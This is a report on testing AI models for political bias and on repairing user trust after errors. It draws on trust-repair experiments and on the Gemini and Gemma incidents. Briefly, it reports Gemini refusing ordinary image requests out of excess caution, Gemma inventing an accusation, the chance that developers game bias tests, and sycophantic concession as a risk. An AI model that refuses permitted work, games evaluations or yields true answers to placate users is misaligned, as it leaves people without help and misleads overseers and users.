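Developers have begun to test their models for political bias, though they define it differently. *AI's Political Architecture* describes the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias, while Anthropic aimed for even-handedness and released its test for others to use. Anthropic's report on its Opus 4.5 model also covered how well the model presented opposing perspectives and how often it refused to answer. Reporting refusals matters because a model that refuses to answer could otherwise look even-handed.

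Both companies used their own AI models to score the answers. That makes the tests cheap to repeat, but Hall found that models' ratings of political bias often differed from those of ordinary Americans. A distrustful public is also unlikely to accept a company's scores for its own product. Brookings adds that outsiders couldn't tell whether the two companies were measuring the same thing or whether a developer could game the tests. A panel of users from both parties would be slower and more expensive, but the people the operator is trying to reach would give its verdict more weight.

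A 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sought to restrict federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings, the order defines ideological bias broadly, including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Being truthful and being seen as neutral can conflict when one party rejects a settled fact, because a model that hedges until both parties find it neutral is no longer truthful. Company tests can create the same conflict if they reward a model for giving both sides equal space on every topic. To avoid this, a test would have to separate questions of fact from questions of value, then score answers to the first for accuracy and answers to the second for fairness.

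Brookings cites researchers at Stanford who think perfect political neutrality is impossible, because training data contain biases and even a moderate position is a political one. They suggest that developers approximate it, for instance by presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labelling an answer as non-neutral. Limiting the viewpoints to reasonable ones gives the developer grounds to leave out a view that the evidence has refuted.

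### One question, two answers

Suppose the user whose party lost the local election asks how many postal ballots officials threw out to steal it. She has read that the number was 4,000, but the true figure is 2,100. Her candidate lost by 3,500 votes, so the rejected ballots could have changed the result only if her figure were right.

A poor answer might read:

> Claims that the election was stolen are baseless misinformation that experts have debunked. Officials rejected 2,100 postal ballots. Voters should rely on official sources, not partisan websites.

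A better answer states the same fact:

> Officials rejected 2,100 postal ballots, mostly because of missing or mismatched signatures. The figure of 4,000 that you may have seen is how many they set aside at first, and they counted 1,900 of those after the voters fixed the problem. Your candidate lost by 3,500 votes, so the rejected ballots could not have changed the result even if every one had been for her. Observers from both parties signed the record of the count, which is on the county's website. A later audit found no sign that officials had treated either party's voters differently, though it criticised the county for sending 140 correction notices late. Whether the signature rule is too strict is a separate question, and people's answers tend to depend on whether they care more about security or access.

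The poor answer is accurate, but it gives the user little reason to change her mind. The assistant criticises her before answering her question, cites only officials she already distrusts, and gives two conflicting figures without explaining the difference. She could easily conclude that it is on the other side.

The better answer gives the number first, in case she stops reading. It then explains where her own figure came from, so she can accept the correction without deciding that the site she trusts invented the figure. The observers' signatures give her a source from her own party. The answer also mentions the late notices, a true point in her side's favour that a slanted assistant would probably have left out. It rejects the idea that officials stole the election and gives evidence, without calling the idea misinformation. It gives a balanced treatment only to the signature rule, because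 only that part depends on values.

Some of these choices could backfire. A user looking for proof of fraud may focus on the 140 late notices and ignore everything else. The longer answer might also seem defensive. Just deleting "baseless" and "thoroughly debunked" from the poor answer probably wouldn't help much, judging by how little conservatives reacted to milder words in the MSNBC headlines.

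The operator can compare the two answers in an experiment with 392 people in each group, as in the earlier two-group calculation. The operator should also ask participants how many ballots officials rejected and whether those ballots could have changed the result. If the better answer raises trust but leaves more people thinking that the result was in doubt, the operator should rewrite that answer, starting with the sentence about the late notices.

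## Repairing trust after an error

The last part of the claim is that trust lost over an identity-laden question is harder to win back than trust lost over a routine error. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's trust before an error, after it, and after an attempted repair:

share recovered = (trust after repair − trust after error) ÷ (trust before error − trust after error)

Trust is harder to repair after a political error than after a neutral one if people regain a smaller share of the trust they lost. A political error could also leave trust lower after a repair simply because it lowered trust more in the first place. In the invented test results from earlier, a wrong political answer lowered trust by 0.8 points and a wrong neutral one by 0.5. If an apology restored 60% of each loss, trust would still be down 0.32 points after the political error and 0.20 after the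 neutral one, even though both were equally easy to repair.

Nobody seems to have tested whether trust in an AI is harder to repair after a political error than after other errors. Most studies of repair measure trust only once, at the end, and most of the errors they examine concern matters such as tax returns, nutrition or failed deliveries. These studies can help an operator choose between repairs, but they are weak evidence on this question.

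### Deciding whether the answer was false

Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after "an actual or perceived trust violation". This definition covers both versions of the ballot example, in which the assistant gives either a wrong figure or a right one that the user doesn't believe. She may be equally annoyed in both cases, but an honest assistant can retract only the wrong figure.

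When a user objects, the assistant should check the evidence again before replying, because the user may be right. If its answer was false, it should admit the error and correct it. If the answer was true, it should keep to it and explain the evidence. If the evidence is weaker than it first seemed, the assistant should say that it is no longer certain.

Apologising for a true answer implies that the answer was false, even though it may seem polite. Conceding the point to regain the user's trust would be sycophancy. The assistant can still apologise for something it did get wrong, such as failing to mention that officials had at first set aside 4,000 ballots.

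A robot experiment gives some idea of how well an explanation works when the machine was right. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was getting someone else out of the building, but the player couldn't see this rescue. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy", and the rest were told about the evacuation. The robot was available again 30 seconds later. Players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

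| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

Trust fell by more than three points in both groups, and the explanation made a clear difference only later. An operator who asks for a rating right after giving an explanation could wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed.

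A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gave a less encouraging result. Scores fell by 6.4 points out of 100 among players who got the short message and by 5.8 among those who got the explanation. Webb and colleagues treat only the first fall as a real decline because only that one was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. With 19 people in each group, the benefit of explaining is uncertain.

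Players with more negative attitudes towards robots trusted the robot less after the game, though not before it, which suggests that trust may be harder to repair when the audience is already distrustful. People also accept an evacuation as a reason more easily than evidence about an election their own party lost.

### Apology and denial

If the answer was false, the operator has to decide what the assistant should say about the error. Much of the advice on this goes back to experiments on how people judge each other. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students watched a video of an interview for a senior accounting job. The interviewer mentioned a report that the applicant had once understated a client's income on a tax return. In some versions she had not known the tax rules well enough (a competence violation), and in others she had done it on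 purpose (an integrity violation). She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

An apology generally worked better than a denial when the accusation was about competence. When it was about integrity, students who heard the job candidate deny it rated her integrity higher than those who heard her apologize. They were also more willing to hire her and would have given her more responsibility. Denying the accusation instead of apologizing did not have this effect on how competent she seemed.

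The explanation is that an apology lowers trust by confirming that the person did wrong, and raises it by signaling that she means to do better. A denial weakens both effects. A lie reveals more about character than a mistake does about skill, so admitting a fraud lowers trust more than admitting a mistake does. The intention to improve therefore outweighs the admission after a mistake, but not after a fraud.

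An operator that denies its users' suspicions of political bias may lose trust if the denial is later shown to be false. In the second experiment by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 444 students read the applicant's reply and then an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. They trusted her less if her reply turned out to be untrue, whether she had denied something she did or apologised for something she didn't do. But when she was guilty of a deliberate violation, they trusted her almost as much on most measures if she had lied about it as if she had admitted it from the start.

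An honest assistant can't take advantage of that, because it may deny only what is untrue. If the ballot figure was wrong, the assistant has to admit it, even to a user who thinks the error was deliberate. It can deny favouring a party only if there is good evidence that it doesn't, and it usually can't observe why it made a particular error. The operator is better placed to check whether the assistant's errors hurt both parties equally often, and it can publish the result.

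An honest reply to the suspicious user might then admit the wrong number, deny any slant and link to that record. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues tested apologies and denials only separately, so their results don't show how well a reply that combines them would work. Neither an apology nor a denial alone seems to have restored trust completely.

Other research also casts doubt on a simple rule of denying integrity violations. Fuoli et al. note in *Denial outperforms apology* that crisis communication specialists have generally advised companies to apologise. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* describes an experiment in which 368 people judged an organisation after an ethical failure. An apology helped because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept responsibility, but it also did some harm, presumably because the organisation was accepting the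 blame.

Where an apology places the blame may also matter. Gao and Yan (2022), in *Verbal or Written?*, describe earlier findings that an apology for an integrity violation works better if it blames outside circumstances, while an apology for a competence violation works better if the person accepts the blame. Webb and colleagues cite a similar result for a robot that ignored a person's directions. Blaming an outside cause repaired the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired the least. An operator can honestly blame an outside cause only when there was one, for instance if the county had published the wrong ballot figure.

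*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested replies that neither confirmed nor denied an accusation, in two experiments with participants from two countries. Such replies were a poor choice whether the violation concerned competence or integrity, because they left the suspicion of guilt in place and gave no sign of improvement. An assistant that changes the subject when a user accuses it of bias may have the same problem.

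### Apologising for a biased answer

*Who's Sorry Now* tested apologies for three chatbot errors, one of which involved gender. Its 162 participants watched a fictional user, Alice, tell a chatbot that she liked problem solving and teamwork. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and Alice asked whether it would have given a boy the same advice. The chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong in a second conversation and made up an academic reference in a third.

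Participants then chose between two apologies at a time. One was just "I'm sorry", another explained the cause of the error, and a third expressed concern about its effect on Alice. Each came with a good answer to her question.

People preferred the explanation after the wrong reservation time and had no clear preference after the invented reference. After the biased answer, they preferred the apology acknowledging that biased advice can unfairly limit people's choices. The explanation for that answer blamed stereotypes in the training data, and it did no better than the bare apology because some participants saw it as an excuse. This fits poorly with the finding that blaming outside circumstances helps after an integrity violation. Perhaps people don't regard training data as an outside circumstance, since the company chose it.

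People disagreed about whether the biased answer was a minor or a major error. One participant thought Alice "seems overly sensitive", while another saw "blatant sexism in its programming". *Who's Sorry Now* puts distrust after the biased answer at about 15%, between the shares for the wrong time and the invented reference, though this figure appears only in the text and not in the table of reactions.

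No single apology is likely to suit both groups. A long one may irritate people who saw little wrong, and some participants found the concerned version too "emotionally woke". The study did not test a short apology that plainly describes the mistake, but an operator with a politically mixed audience could try one, such as "I made an assumption about you that you gave me no reason to make", followed by a better answer.

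Participants also rated whether they would trust the chatbot to be right next time. They were less willing to do so after the biased answer than after the wrong reservation time, but the invented reference lowered their willingness about as much as the biased answer did. Since the invented reference had nothing to do with identity, these ratings don't clearly show that errors about identity reduce trust more than other errors.

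These ratings concern the errors, not the apologies. The study shows which apology people liked best, but not whether any of them restored trust, and the chatbot apologised in every conversation participants saw. They were also judging an error made in a conversation with Alice, not with them.

The form of an apology may matter too. In three experiments, Gao and Yan found that written apologies restored more trust after integrity violations, and spoken apologies restored more after competence violations. In the first, 499 students in China read about a job applicant who had apologised either in writing or in speech. Gao and Yan think a letter works because it is formal and lasting. A chatbot's apology is written, but it appears instantly and takes no effort, so a signed statement from the company may be closer to what they tested.

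### Explanations and promises from a machine that keeps failing

A repair that protects existing trust may do nothing for people who start with little trust. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, analysed the choices of 16 people playing hospital workers. In each of 60 rounds, they could send a robot to deliver medicine alone or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. After a failure, it gave an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

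The researchers fitted a model in which each person's trust was either high or low, and estimated how often it changed after each event.

| Event | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

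Denial was the best way to keep high trust but never rebuilt low trust. The model estimated a 94% chance that a participant began with low trust, so these results may be more relevant to a distrustful audience than most. For such people, a successful delivery did more than any message. If each success has a 21% chance of winning a person over, three in a row would do so with a probability of

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%.

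The long explanations may have worked partly because they also reported a repair. In one, the robot said that a smudged camera lens had caused the error and that a staff member had cleaned it. Mangalindan and colleagues recommend using denials only when they are true.

The differences between messages are very uncertain because only 16 people took part. The model also estimated trust from whether people sent the robot alone, which measures reliance. All the failures looked like problems of competence or circumstance, so the figures don't show how someone who suspects dishonesty would react.

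Attempts to repair trust seem to become less effective if the errors continue. Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. The researchers tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises. According to the University of Michigan, none of these strategies had fully restored trust after three mistakes.

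How well a repair works may also depend on the listener. According to an abstract archived by CPS-VO, an online research network, people's attitudes changed how well repairs worked across three violations, and affected promises the most. This is plausible because a promise gives no evidence beyond the word of a source the listener already doubts.

An operator can estimate how likely an assistant is to break a promise never to give another wrong election figure. Suppose it gets 2% of such questions wrong and a user asks 50 more of them. The chance of at least one further error is

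1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The assistant would probably break its promise, which would give her a new reason to distrust it. A chatbot may be unable to keep such a promise, since a correction in one conversation need not change its answers in another. A narrower promise that the operator controls is safer, such as correcting the ballot figure for all users by a certain date.

### Correcting the error first

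An assistant can also correct an error before the user finds it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. Drew then told them a common health myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. They later received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

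| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | Drew's expertise, from 1 to 7 | Fall in belief in the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three sources changed people's beliefs about equally well, but Drew seemed more trustworthy and more expert after correcting itself, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Some people took the correction as a sign of honesty. When Dr. Kerry exposed the error, one participant decided that Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

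Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. However, they did not measure trust before the error, and everyone received a correction, so self-correction may have prevented a loss of trust or only reduced it. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis also included only about 102 people.

Political errors can touch on a user's identity in a way that an error about the iron in spinach rarely does. A suspicious user might see the correction of a political error as damage control, particularly if she thinks somebody was about to expose the error. But an assistant biased against her side would be unlikely to offer a prompt correction that helps it.

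Research shows that news outlets can lose trust when they reveal an error that people had not noticed. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. Participants then saw a retraction from CBC, criticism from an outsider, both, or neither.

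| What participants saw | Gain in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's criticism | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | 0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | 0.57 | −0.14 |

The study measured the accuracy of people's beliefs and their trust in the outlet on four-point scales, and compared them with people who saw neither message. About 63% of that comparison group believed the story, compared with 19% of people who saw only the retraction. The retraction improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.91 standard deviations and lowered trust much less, by 0.12.

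When an outsider had already criticised the story, retracting it lowered trust by a further 0.08 points and improved accuracy by 0.41. Retracting it before the criticism did not measurably protect trust.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the chatbot experiment, in which the source did better by correcting itself. In the news experiment, the outsider only raised questions about the CBC story, and more than half of the people who saw that criticism still believed the story. In the chatbot experiment, every source clearly explained that Drew had been wrong. The news experiment's comparison group also never learned about the error, so the experiment's results combine the loss of trust from discovering a mistake with any gain from the outlet's honesty in admitting it.

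Trust in CBC fell most among people who had trusted the media most. An operator with a sceptical audience might therefore lose less trust, though perhaps only because sceptics have less to lose. The result also may not generalise, because Freitag and colleagues chose an obscure story from an outlet that few Americans have strong feelings about. They did not check later whether the lost trust returned.

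Political corrections may reduce trust more than other corrections do. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but people who read political ones trusted the news less and thought the media more biased than people in control groups did. The effect was strongest when a fact-check debunked a falsehood that suited the reader's views.

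The fact-checks corrected other people's false claims, so they resemble an assistant telling a user an unwelcome truth more than an assistant admitting its own error. They still give reason to expect some loss of trust from an accurate correction on politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes related research. The researchers suggest giving more detail and avoiding dramatic "debunking" language, but only as ideas for future studies.

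### Showing that the fault is gone

Showing that a machine has improved may repair trust better than anything it can say. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which demonstrating the system's improvement raised trust above its starting level. Similarly, in the delivery experiment, a success was twice as likely as a long explanation to turn low trust into high trust.

If an assistant loses a user's trust over an election question, giving correct film dates would not be enough to restore it, because a politically biased source would get those right too. The evidence has to address the suspected bias. The operator could let the user ask the election question again, show her the source for the new answer, and publish the assistant's error rates on claims that favour each party. Ideally, someone she trusts would check those rates.

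Good behaviour in an unrelated area can still raise trust somewhat. Maliqi and colleagues had 204 employees in Switzerland watch an interview with a job candidate accused of sending a sensitive email to a whole department. Participants trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied it, as the earlier experiments would predict for a competence violation. Everyone then learned that she had helped to keep a local volleyball club going. This raised trust by about the same amount in both groups, so the gap between them remained.

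Users have to come back before they can see any improvement. In the University of Michigan's *Robot*, an article about the experiment with three violations, Esterwood warns that people may work around a robot after it makes a mistake and may never see that it has learned from it. A correction inside the assistant will reach only the users who stayed, so an operator may have to reach former users through an email, a news outlet or an organisation they belong to.

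### Repairs for errors about the user

When a voice assistant mishears a user's accent or her mother's name, the user knows that the error is real, so the assistant has nothing to deny. *Designing for Harm Reduction* asked its 16 interviewees, most of them from more than one culture, to write the messages they would like to hear after an error. Wenzel and Kaufman combined these with research from psychology into four proposals:

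- Accept the blame, for example by having the assistant say that it misheard and not that the user was unclear.
- Affirm a part of the user's identity that the error didn't touch, such as her taste in music.
- Respect cultural differences. One participant explained that Koreans tend to praise what a person does, while Americans praise the person.
- Keep messages short, and include affirmations only now and then.

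The affirmation should not mention the user's ethnicity or language. When an error has just made someone feel inadequate, a reminder of an ideal can make her feel further from it. Some participants also found comments about their heritage intrusive, or insincere coming from a large company.

Wenzel and Kaufman did not test any of these proposals. Accepting blame has the best support. *Designing for Harm Reduction* cites research in which voice assistants seemed more intelligent and likeable when they accepted blame and apologised sincerely, but that research did not focus on the people whom voice assistants misunderstand most often. The case for affirmations comes mainly from psychology experiments that did not involve voice assistants.

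Affirmations also raise a problem of honesty. Wenzel and Kaufman suggest that they work best when people don't notice them, but an operator who secretly uses a compliment to restore trust is manipulating the user. An honest operator could accept the blame without adding a compliment.

A kind message doesn't help the assistant recognise the name next time. Wenzel and Kaufman also urge developers to add more names to the data their products use, which would prevent some of the errors. Researchers could easily test the messages by adapting Wenzel et al.'s experiment, which used scripted errors. Half of the participants who heard many errors would also hear the assistant accept the blame, and everyone would rate the assistant before and after.

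### Google's withdrawals of Gemini images and Gemma

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse people where this was historically wrong, for instance as German soldiers in the Second World War. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Google responded by stopping Gemini from generating images of people.

The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, apologised on the company's blog. He said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where showing a range was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become far more cautious than Google intended. He promised that Google would act on problems it found, but not that Gemini would never again produce offensive or inaccurate images. Google began to restore images of people in late August with a new image model, starting with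 paying users.

Google apologized for Gemini's wrong images, explained them, made a limited promise and later changed the product. But its explanation could have confirmed some users' suspicions, because Google called the images a mistake while acknowledging that it had deliberately tuned Gemini to show diverse people. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, people believed less in a robot's goodwill after learning that it had made a deliberate choice. Users who already thought Google had a political aim may have paid more attention to the tuning than to the mistake.

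In autumn 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google that Gemma, its family of open models for developers, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Blackburn called this defamation and accused Google's AI systems of a pattern of bias against conservatives. In early November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but still let developers use it by other means. The company said it had never intended Gemma for consumers or for factual questions, and that all AI developers struggle with models that make things up.

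Blackburn described an integrity violation, but Google's public statement treated it as a competence violation and did not respond to the charge of bias. If people react to companies as they do to job applicants, that silence would have done little to reassure anyone who believed the charge. Withdrawing Gemma prevented similar errors on the site, but it also meant that sceptics could not check there whether the model had improved.

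Google's statements included no measure of trust before or after either incident, so they can't show whether these repairs worked. A useful measure would have asked the same people about Gemini in January and September 2024, and about a rival chatbot as a comparison:

effect of the incident and repair = change in trust in Gemini − change in trust in the rival

The results would have to be reported separately for each party, since averaging them could hide a loss among Republicans. The comparison with the rival would also understate the loss if the incident made people trust the rival less. Google would have needed another survey after the images appeared but before it apologised to separate the effect of the repair from that of the incident.

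### Choosing a repair

The table lists the most promising honest repair for each kind of error. None of the studies behind it tested a repair for identity-related errors on people who distrusted the source from the start.

| Error | Repair | Main evidence | Tested on identity-laden errors? | Tested on distrustful people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact that looks like a mistake | Have the assistant correct it and apologise | Ratings of a chatbot and of job applicants | No | No |
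| Wrong fact that looks like bias | Admit the error, and deny bias only with evidence | Ratings of job applicants who made a pure denial | No | No |
| True answer that the user disbelieves | Keep the answer and explain it | Trust in a robot that refused to help for a good reason | No | No, but people with negative views of robots trusted it less afterwards |
| Error that users have not noticed | Retract it openly | Beliefs about a news story and trust in the outlet | No | No, but trust fell less among people who trusted the media less |
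| Stereotyped answer | Acknowledge its effect without blaming the training data | Preferences between apologies, not trust | Yes | No |
| Misheard name or accent | Accept the blame briefly and improve recognition | Interviews and research on other users | No | No |
| Repeated failures | Fix the fault, then show the improvement | Reliance on a delivery robot | No | Partly, since most participants seem to have begun with low trust |
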